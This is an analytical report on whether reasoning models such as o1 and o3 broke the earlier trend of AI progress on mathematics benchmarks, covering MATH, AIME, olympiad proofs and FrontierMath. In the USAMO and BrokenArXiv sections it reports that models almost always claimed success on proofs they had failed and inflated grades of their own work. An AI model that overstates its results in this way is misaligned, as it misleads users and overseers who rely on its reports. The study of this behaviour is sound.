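Many useful conclusions don't require a scale with equal steps. Changing the scale doesn't affect which of two models scored higher, the date a model first passed 50%, or the number of months a rival took to catch up, as long as scores stay in the same order.

A smooth change of scale also leaves the date of a sharp break unchanged. It multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so it can't create a sudden bend. It can create or remove a gradual one, as when a logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. Lewis's explanation requires a scale with a sudden bend of its own, at the point where one set of tasks gives way to another. This can be partly tested, because a bend in the scale should affect every series of models that reaches that level, including ordinary language models released later, whereas a real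 effect of reasoning training should appear mainly in reasoning models.

Forecasts are fairly robust to the choice of scale. Epoch AI compares possible trends by fitting them to early data and measuring how far they miss later results, mainly those of the next six months. Converting a forecast of 80% to another scale doesn't change what it predicts, so anyone can still check it against the actual score. But the scale affects how much a miss near 0% or 100% counts, so changing it could reverse the ranking of two trends that predict almost equally well.

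Ratios of speed, such as "progress has doubled", and figures in years of earlier progress always depend on the scale, because both compare steps on different parts of it. That is why the same ten-point gain could be worth anything from 0.36 to 0.61 of a year in the example above. Log-odds are still a reasonable choice, because a unit has a definite meaning in terms of the odds of a right answer. "Three years of earlier progress on this benchmark" can be true of those odds without meaning that AI became three years more intelligent or more useful.

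The choice of scale matters least when corrected scores stay between about 20% and 80%. Within that range, a gain of ten percentage points is at most about a third larger in log-odds at the edges than in the middle. A break from the trend that appears in this range in both percentages and log-odds is much more convincing than one that depends on log-odds magnifying the last few points below the ceiling.

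## Did competition mathematics scores rise faster than before?

The answer depends mostly on MATH, the only competition mathematics test with a long enough record. AIME and OTIS Mock AIME are harder and had more room for improvement in 2024.

### The MATH record

The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in March 2021, a version of GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, got 6.9% of the problems right. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, got 5.2%. Accuracy rose so slowly with size that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

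A big gain came 16 months later with Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). They built it by further training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH with one attempt at each problem, up from PaLM's 8.8%, and 50.3% when the most common answer from 64 attempts counted.

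The table gives single-attempt scores. Those from November 2023 onwards come from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of its test code and results, except the score OpenAI announced for the unfinished o1.

| Date | Model | MATH score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 with extra training | 6.9% | −2.60 |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 33.6% | −0.68 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 0.59 |
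| January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, first update | 64.5% | 0.60 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, second update | 73.4% | 1.02 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 76.6% | 1.19 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 85.5% | 1.77 |
| September 2024 (announced) | o1, unfinished | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| December 2024 | o1, as released | 96.4% | 3.29 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 97.8% | 3.79 |

The original GPT-4 has no entry in *simple-evals*. From o1 onwards, OpenAI used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems of the same kind. Using 500 problems adds a sampling error of about one percentage point to o1's score.

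### How far ahead was o1?

Fitting a line to the three models released by the end of 2023 gives a rate of 1.19 log-odds units a year. Adding the three from 2024 gives 1.12. The next table shows each line's prediction for 12 September 2024 and how many years ahead of that line the new models were.

| Baseline period | Predicted score | o1-preview | o1, as announced | o1, as released in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
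| To the end of 2023 | 85% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| To 12 September 2024 | 82% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first reasoning model that people could use was therefore almost exactly on trend. The full o1 was about a year ahead of trend. Its gain over GPT-4o equalled 1.4 or 1.5 years of progress at the earlier rate, and OpenAI announced o1 only four months after releasing GPT-4o.

This lead is fairly convincing because the six earlier models' scores lie close to a straight line. Their scatter implies a 95% prediction range of 71% to 89% for September 2024, which includes o1-preview's score but not o1's. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because three of the six models are versions of GPT-4 Turbo and so aren't fully independent.

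Test settings are a bigger problem. OpenAI reported a MATH score of 60.3% for GPT-4o in its o1 announcement but 76.6% in *simple-evals*. The company warns in *simple-evals* that scores are sensitive to prompting, which may explain the gap. The gap equals about eight months of earlier progress. If the same settings had lowered GPT-4 Turbo's log-odds by as much, o1 would have been 2.3 years ahead of the 2023 baseline instead of one year.

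Other reasonable choices make o1's lead smaller. Starting the 2023 baseline from GPT-3's 5.2% reduces it to 0.8 years, and using raw percentages instead of log-odds reduces it to 0.6 years. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already public and scored 19.1%, but adding it to the baseline changes the lead by less than a tenth of a year.

Epoch AI's results provide a check because it ran all the models itself with nearly the same instructions. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes the test, which consists of the 1,324 hardest problems in the MATH test set. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 21%, GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, scored 36%, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 48%. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 68%, and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, which scored 81%.

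The two scores from 2023 give a rate of 1.9 log-odds units a year, and all three give 1.3. Against these baselines, o1-preview was between a month or two behind trend and three months ahead, and o1-mini was about three to nine months ahead. Five months of history is a very weak basis for the faster rate, but as in the full MATH record, o1-preview was close to trend and some related models were ahead.

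### The forecasts that Minerva broke

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create MATH, started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks would be in the middle of each year from 2022 to 2025, with prizes for accuracy. They expected a best score on MATH of 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by mid-2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress by 2025.

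Google published Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved. The score was nearly what forecasters had expected for 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that it was far in the tail of their predictions for 2022. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, for a separate forecast, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its prediction for 2026.

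The forecasters' 12.7% was too low, but it would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier, when the best published score was still 6.9%. Part of the jump also reflects gaps in testing, because davinci-002 could already score 19.1% but nobody had published a score for it on the full test.

Minerva seems to have been at least as far ahead of its forecast as o1 was ahead of its trend, although a forecast isn't the same as a trend line. Minerva scored 1.9 log-odds units above the forecast, or about 1.6 years of progress at the rate of the 2023 baseline. Majority voting supplied about a third of that gap. The gains from training also look similar. Further training on mathematics raised PaLM's single-attempt score by 1.66 log-odds units, while o1 scored 1.72 units higher than GPT-4o (or 2.49 if GPT-4o's lower score is correct).

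Minerva produced a sudden rise on MATH before reasoning models did. In hindsight it looks ordinary, only about two months ahead of the 2023 baseline, partly because it is one of the three points that determine that line. Forecasters in early 2022 had no such line to extend. The o1 result is better evidence of a break because it is measured against a trend that earlier models had already established, even if Minerva was more surprising at the time.

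Forecasters adjusted quickly after Minerva. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with further mathematical training and majority voting. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast from a year earlier. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median forecast of 80% for 2024 and only a 5% chance of a score above 95%. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% at the end of 2024. Progress in 2024 was therefore surprisingly fast by the experts' forecasts, but just within the range they had considered plausible.

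### AIME 2024

The gains look much larger on AIME. OpenAI published both single-attempt and majority-vote scores.

| Model | One attempt | Most common answer from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting raises every model's score, but it doesn't explain the difference between models, since the gain from GPT-4o to o1 is 3.3 log-odds units with one attempt and 3.5 with voting. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, puts the median human score at 4 to 6 problems out of 15. GPT-4o solved 1 or 2, o1-preview between 6 and 7, and o1 about 11.

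OpenAI reports that o3 scored 95.2% on AIME with tools, which help a lot because a program can often try every possible answer. The AI directory There's An AI For That lists o3 at 91.6%. That figure is less reliable, and it isn't a majority-vote score either. The two scores differ by about one problem in 30.

With so few problems, the standard error is large. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* problems, the standard error of its score is at most about

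√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that gets half the problems right, the standard error is 13 percentage points on one 15-problem exam and 9 points on a year's two exams combined. Running the model many times removes the luck of individual attempts, but not the luck of which problems the organisers set. OpenAI's AIME 2024 scores appear to cover both exams, since it reported a majority-vote score of 12.5 out of 15, and a majority-vote score on a single exam would be a whole number.

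On 30 problems, the 65-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 is nearly seven standard errors, and the 35-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview is more than three, so neither is plausibly due to chance. The gap between o1 and o3 is less certain, at about 17 points and just under two standard errors.

OpenAI's comparison includes only one non-reasoning model, GPT-4o, so it can't be used to calculate how fast AIME scores were rising before reasoning models. The earlier rate on MATH can't be substituted, because scores on the two tests may rise at different rates as models improve. AIME scores rose by a very large amount within four months, but it is unclear how many years of earlier progress that gain represents. Leaked problems could also account for some of the gain, since AIME 2024 took place before OpenAI released any of these models.

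### OTIS Mock AIME and the ordinary models

Epoch AI's practice test extends the record back a little further. According to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, students in an olympiad training programme wrote its 45 problems, which are harder than MATH Level 5 and easier than FrontierMath. Epoch AI runs most models on the test 16 times, but the standard error from the choice of problems can still be as large as 7 points.

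Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, a score of 3%, and Claude 2.1, released that November, a score of 2%. These scores are too close to zero to establish a rate. If we assume, very roughly, that Claude 2's 3% and GPT-4o's 9.3% came from the same test, the implied rate would make o1's gain worth a little over two years of earlier progress. But changing Claude 2's score by one standard error could move that estimate to anywhere between one year and five. Claude 2 also wasn't a frontier model, since it scored only about half as much as GPT-4 on MATH Level 5.

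OTIS Mock AIME is more useful for checking whether ordinary models sped up at the same time. If they had, something other than reasoning training, such as better data, might explain much of the rise. Epoch AI plotted the two groups separately and found that ordinary models progressed fairly slowly and reasoning models scored far above them. Tülu 3 70B, an ordinary but non-frontier model from November 2024, scored 4%. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 87.2% at its medium setting, according to AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025).

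The MATH results also show no acceleration among ordinary models, although their progress was less slow. An updated Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary model that Google released 12 days after o1-preview, scored 67% on MATH Level 5, one point below o1-preview. From GPT-4 Turbo to this model, the best ordinary scores rose by about 1.5 log-odds units a year, compared with 1.9 between the two 2023 models. GPT-4.5, a large ordinary model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 87.1% on MATH. Extending the earlier trend to that date gives 88% or 91%, depending on the baseline, so ordinary models were if anything slightly behind it.

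This comparison may be biased in both directions. Companies may have put less effort into ordinary models once reasoning models did better, which would make the ordinary trend look slower than it could have been. But some ordinary models learned from reasoning models, which makes the ordinary trend look faster than it would have been without them. DeepSeek, for example, trained its ordinary model V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1.

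Epoch AI also estimated that an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times as much training compute to match an early reasoning model on MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond. For the Claude models, the estimates ranged from no extra compute to a hundred times as much. Epoch AI calls these figures highly uncertain, but they at least suggest that the new method mattered.

### About one year, with a wide margin

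Competition mathematics scores rose faster than before, but on MATH the jump above the earlier trend was modest. The best estimate is that o1 was about one year ahead of that trend, with a plausible range from half a year to a little over two years. The AIME results make the upper half of that range more believable, because the gains were so large and ordinary models showed no similar rise, but the AIME results alone are not enough to estimate the lead in years.

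It is harder to tell whether the yearly rate of progress also changed. In April 2025, o3 was 1.2 or 1.4 years ahead of the earlier trend on MATH, about the same as o1 at its release. Taken at face value, this means progress jumped once and then continued at the old pace. But the two models' scores differ by only 1.4 percentage points, or seven problems out of 500, and neither had much room left to improve. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500* lists GPT-5 at 99.4%, and its *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists the later GPT-5.2 at 99.0%. Both tests were saturated before they could show whether progress had permanently sped up.

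## Do the mathematics gains hold on problems the models had not seen?

The gains mostly hold on unseen problems. On competition problems written after both models came out, o1 beat GPT-4o by about as much as it had on the older problems in OpenAI's own tests. Contamination inflated many models' scores on AIME 2024, but it probably explains no more than a quarter of the gain from GPT-4o to o1. However, the early reasoning models that answered most AIME problems correctly could prove almost nothing at olympiad level.

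### When contamination distorts a trend

When benchmark problems leak into training data, they exaggerate a gain only if they raise the newer model's score more than the older one's, because the gain is the difference between the two scores. Suppose an old model can solve 10% of a test's problems without having seen them, and a new one can solve 75%. A random tenth of the problems then leaks, and any model that trains on a leaked problem always gets it right.

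| Models trained on the leaked problems | Old model's score | New model's score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 75% | 3.3 |
| Both | 19% | 77.5% | 2.7 |
| Only the new one | 10% | 77.5% | 3.4 |

If both models trained on the leaked problems, the measured gain is too small, because the older, weaker model had more to learn from them. If only the new model did, the measured gain is too large, but only slightly, because the new model would have solved three-quarters of those problems anyway.

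Contamination can also distort the earlier trend. MATH scores may have risen from 2021 to 2024 partly because more copies of the problems entered the training data. In that case, real progress was slower than the fitted line, and o1's gain equals more years of earlier progress than the line implies. Contamination would create a false break in the trend only if it jumped at about the time reasoning models arrived.

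Models may have seen old competition problems in training, because reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers and old competitions are an obvious source of them. Companies can also use a benchmark to tune a model or to choose between versions of it, which *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) counts as an indirect form of contamination.

### Old problems against new ones

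The simplest check is to write new problems of the same kind and see whether scores fall. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school word problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text, which suggests they had trained on it. Frontier models showed little or no drop, which suggests that contamination wasn't driving progress at the frontier, at least on easy problems. The study predates reasoning models, so it is better evidence about the earlier trend than about the break from it.

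An easier method is to change the numbers or wording of known problems. Balunovic and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy, because the altered problem still needs the same kind of reasoning as the original, and a model may have learned that reasoning too. They prefer new competitions, whose organisers have already checked the problems for originality.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT run MathArena, a project that tests models within hours or days of each mathematics contest. Each model makes four attempts at every problem, and its score is the average. By late 2025 they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

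Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME. One year's exam can be harder than another's, so they used human contestants' results to work out which 2024 score each 2025 score should correspond to. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better by about 40. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. The researchers think this is because HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

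MathArena tested only a few ordinary models because they score much lower. All the models in the next table came out before the two contests, held in February 2025.

| Model | Kind | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 70.0% | 41.7% |
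| o1, medium setting | Reasoning | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| o3-mini, high setting | Reasoning | 86.7% | 67.5% |

On AIME 2024, OpenAI measured 9.3% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for o1. Both models did slightly better on AIME 2025, where the gap between them was 3.5 log-odds units, compared with 3.3 on the 2024 exam. The comparison is imperfect because the test settings differed and the 2025 exam may have been easier. But if leaked problems had accounted for much of o1's 2024 score and not GPT-4o's, the gap should have shrunk noticeably.

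The two DeepSeek models allow a cleaner comparison because the company built both from the same base model. R1 scored 45 points higher than V3 on AIME 2025 and 28 points higher on HMMT. Most of that difference presumably comes from reasoning training. The full effect of that training may be even larger, because V3 had learned partly from an early version of R1.

MathArena reports a margin of error of about 7 points either way for o1's AIME score. Accounting for the chance variation that comes from using only 30 problems doubles the margin to about 14 points, which is still far less than the 70-point gap between o1 and GPT-4o.

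### Near-copies on the web

New competition problems can resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. The first AIME problem, for instance, closely resembles a Quora question about the number bases *b* in which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7 evenly.

They concluded that the copies did not affect the overall results, since most of the eight were easier problems. In the worst case, o1 solved all eight from memory and GPT-4o solved none of them. On the other 22 problems, o1 would then have averaged 16.5 right answers (75%) and GPT-4o 3.5 (16%). The gain would shrink from 3.5 log-odds units to 2.8, which is still very large. GPT-4o probably solved some of the easy eight as well, so the copies' effect on the gain should be smaller than this.

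By 2026 scores on these contests no longer distinguished the best models from one another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update on MathArena, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. GPT-5.5 came out about two months after the contests, so it could in principle have been trained on the problems.

### How much of o1's gain remains

If contamination added 20 points to o1's 2024 AIME score, the top of the typical range, and nothing to GPT-4o's, o1's score without contamination would be 54%, and the gain would fall from 3.3 log-odds units to 2.5. Like the worst case for near-copies, this removes about a quarter of the gain. The unadjusted 2025 scores suggest no loss, so between three-quarters and all of the AIME gain seems to be real.

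MATH matters more for the estimate in years, but it doesn't get new problems each year. Removing a quarter of the gain on MATH from GPT-4o to o1 would cut o1's lead over the earlier trend from 1.0 or 1.2 years to 0.6 or 0.8 years, depending on the baseline.

That discount is probably too harsh. Memorisation could explain all of o1's lead over the 2023 baseline only if o1 had memorised about two-thirds of the problems it couldn't otherwise solve and earlier models had no similar help. Its AIME 2025 result makes this hard to believe. GPT-4o solved 48% of the hardest MATH problems but only 12% of AIME 2025, so AIME is the harder test. o1 solved 82% of it. If o1 also solved 82% of the hardest MATH problems, which make up about a quarter of that test, and all the easier ones, it would score 95% overall, close to the 94.8% OpenAI announced. This estimate is too high for the easier problems, since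 no model solves them all, but it should be too low for the hardest ones, since they are easier than AIME, so the two errors at least partly offset each other.

OpenAI's reasoning models are therefore still about one year ahead of the earlier trend on MATH, or 0.6 years on a cautious estimate. This finding does not extend to every reasoning model. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview's AIME 2024 score would be a very poor basis for a trend.

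### A right answer and a valid proof

A model can get full marks on AIME, HMMT and MATH problems by spotting a pattern in a few small cases and guessing correctly. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which students qualify for through contests such as AIME, requires a proof that covers every case.

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows the difference between guessing an answer and proving it. The task is to find all positive integers *k* such that, when each number in a row of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power *k*, the average is a whole number in every row. The answer is all even *k*. The row 1, 2, 1 rules out odd *k*, and checking a few more rows makes the answer easy to guess. The hard part is proving that even *k* works in all of the infinitely many rows.

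Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the six problems to reasoning models within hours of the problems' release, and each model attempted each problem four times. The four graders had all been members of their national olympiad teams or reached the final stage of selection. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them marked each solution out of seven, with credit for partial progress. In the first round they didn't know which model had written each solution.

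Every model in that round scored below 5%. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0 points out of 42, o1-pro (a version of o1 that uses more computing power) 1.2 and o3-mini 0.9. Models the team added later did better on the same problems, mostly by solving the two easiest. OpenAI's o3 scored 22%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% and an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 30%. The graders knew more about where these later solutions came from, and some of the models were released well after the contest.

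The AIME and USAMO problems of 2025 were both new to o1, which scored 82% on the AIME, while o1-pro scored 3% on the USAMO. The low USAMO scores therefore don't mean that the AIME results came from memory. The USAMO is harder, but training also matters, because rewarding a model for its final answer doesn't penalise gaps in the argument. Petrov and colleagues found signs of such training in the solutions. Models often generalised from patterns in small cases without proof, and they put final answers in boxes even when a problem asked only for a proof. On Problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify, then gave the single number 2 as its answer, apparently because it treated the problem as having one integer answer.

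The models also almost always wrote that they had solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous proof. The models of the time also could not reliably grade one another's proofs, and o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points when human graders gave them 0.9.

Scores rose fast over the next year. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 47%. GPT-5.5, which came out the month after the contest, scored 98%. Three models did the first marking this time, but people reviewed all the solutions and changed few scores. In the 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates, the official jury gave 86% to a system built on a DeepSeek model, enough for a place among the top three humans.

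It is impossible to say how many years of earlier progress this represents, because Petrov and colleagues tested only reasoning models and cite just one earlier study of full proofs by non-reasoning models, which covered two old models. The results show that the first reasoning models improved at finding answers well before they could write olympiad proofs, so a break from the earlier trend in one kind of mathematics needn't appear in another at the same time.

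Models have improved more slowly at reporting failure than at solving problems. For its BrokenArXiv test, the MathArena team altered results from new research papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

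### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six proof problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, earned 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems needed two to three days of computation. In 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), a version of Gemini worked directly from the official text and finished within the students' limit of 4.5 hours.

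| IMO | Model | Points out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's advanced Gemini model | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's unreleased model | 35 | Three former medallists |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 16 | MathArena's graders |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | MathArena's graders |
| 2025 | o3 | 7 | MathArena's graders |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | The IMO's official process |

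Both companies' models reached the gold-medal standard by solving five problems. Google DeepMind says the IMO's coordinators graded its model's solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. OpenAI stayed outside the official process. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's three graders worked independently and agreed on the scores. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that neither model used tools or the internet, though Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on IMO questions.

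Some of the marking that year was rather informal. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* complains that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Students' marks follow confidential schemes and are settled through discussions that keep them consistent. Hasty marking could easily shift a score by a few points, but it is unlikely to have turned failed attempts into five complete proofs. Both companies published their solutions for anyone to check.

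The public models did much worse, even though MathArena had each model write 32 proofs per answer and pick the best by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament. One grader looked at some of the unselected proofs and guessed that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. GPT-5 did best of the group but still fell three points short of a bronze medal.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals were weaker evidence of a leap than they seemed. Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve one medium-difficulty problem in the best of four attempts, and neither company's experimental model solved the hardest problem, so the problems in between left little room to show progress. The experimental models' advantage over public models may have been largely reliability. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that public models had solved each of five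 problems at a similar level at least once, whereas the experimental models solved all three such problems at the IMO in a single attempt.

In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score. Companies had to submit their answers by a deadline and received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

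Gold-medal performance had also become cheap. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is free to download, scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, at a cost of 12 cents.

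## What can FrontierMath show with almost no earlier record?

FrontierMath results show that reasoning models solved hard, unpublished problems that earlier models almost never solved. The results can't show whether this broke a trend, because the benchmark was six weeks old when OpenAI announced o3's score.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath on 7 November 2024, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a survey write-up by Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), lists the first scores as 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1% for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini. The first reasoning models therefore did no better than ordinary ones, and the difference between 1% and 2% is far too small to give an earlier rate of improvement. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. The Obsolete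 Newsletter quotes Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, calling this "far better than our team expected so soon after release".

### How big is the step from 2% to 25%?

In log-odds, o3's gain on FrontierMath is 2.8 units, compared with 1.7 for the gain from GPT-4o to o1 on MATH. But scores near zero depend on very few solved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the size of the set OpenAI used as 180 problems, so a score of 25% means 45 solved. On the same set, the best launch model would have solved about four. The table shows how o3's gain changes with the number solved by the launch model.

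| Problems solved by the best earlier model | Score | Log-odds | Gain to o3's 45 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | −5.19 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1.1% | −4.49 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.2% | −3.78 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4.4% | −3.07 | 2.0 |

A model that solves 4 problems out of 180 could have a true success rate from 0.6% to 5.6% (the 95% interval). That uncertainty alone puts o3's gain between 1.7 and 4.0 units. Uncertainty in o3's own score adds only about 0.3 units either way. The difference between 4 problems and 45 is too large to be luck, so the gain is real, but its size is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

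Small counts would distort a back-test in the same way. Suppose the original GPT-4, from March 2023, had solved one of the 180 problems, and the best model a year and a half later had solved four. Scores would have risen by 0.9 log-odds units a year, and o3's gain would equal three years of earlier progress. If GPT-4 had solved two problems, the gain would equal six years. If it had solved none, the equivalent could not be calculated, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

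### What did OpenAI's 25% measure?

OpenAI's chart showed two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one just over 25%, with no explanation of the difference. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering.

After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test, and the model scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the smaller o4-mini did better, at 15% to 19%. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test and could only suggest reasons for the gap between its result and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing power. It had also used a different set of problems, 180 instead of Epoch AI's 290. Another reason was that the released o3 was a different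 model from the one OpenAI had shown in December, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize.

Later experiments give some idea of how much extra computing can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems. The model solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in the 32 runs, a gain of 0.7 log-odds units if someone can always pick out the right answer. The gap between 10% and 25% is larger, at 1.1 units, so repeated attempts probably don't account for all of it, although longer reasoning within each attempt may work differently.

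Epoch AI's highest score for o3 later rose to about 18.7%, which closes much of the gap between 10% and 25%. From the 2% at launch, o3's gain is 1.7 log-odds units at a score of 10%, 2.4 at 18.7% and 2.8 at 25%.

In January 2025, Fortune (2025) described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI was still finalising that set after the o3 announcement. Its contract also required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which it got only shortly before o3 appeared.

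Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath didn't know that OpenAI had funded it. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that started the dispute, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark and that the problems would stay fully private. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. The Decoder reports that he also said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. That promise would still let OpenAI use the problems to choose between versions of a model. The forum post repeats a second-hand claim that OpenAI did something like this, but offers no direct evidence.

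If access helped OpenAI a lot, its models should do worse on problems whose solutions it can't see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

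These results come from later models, so they don't show whether the December version of o3 earned its score. It is more reassuring that Google, which had no access to the problems, had passed the disputed score by October 2025, when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 29% in a single run. It is therefore safe to say that models reached 25% within a year of the benchmark's release. The claim that one did so within six weeks depends on OpenAI's own test.

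### From 2% to saturation

FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, came out in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by doing a few weeks of research in their own field and condensing the result into a question with a checkable answer. According to henry, models had solved only three of the problems by that month, across all attempts, and had relied on correct assumptions that they didn't properly justify.

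| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models at launch | 2% | |
| December 2024 | o3, unreleased (OpenAI's test) | 25% | |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | |
| July 2025 | Best model at Tier 4's launch | | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
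| By September 2026, corrected problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 83.0% |
| By September 2026, corrected problems | Claude Fable 5 | | 90.2% |
| September 2026, corrected problems | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% |

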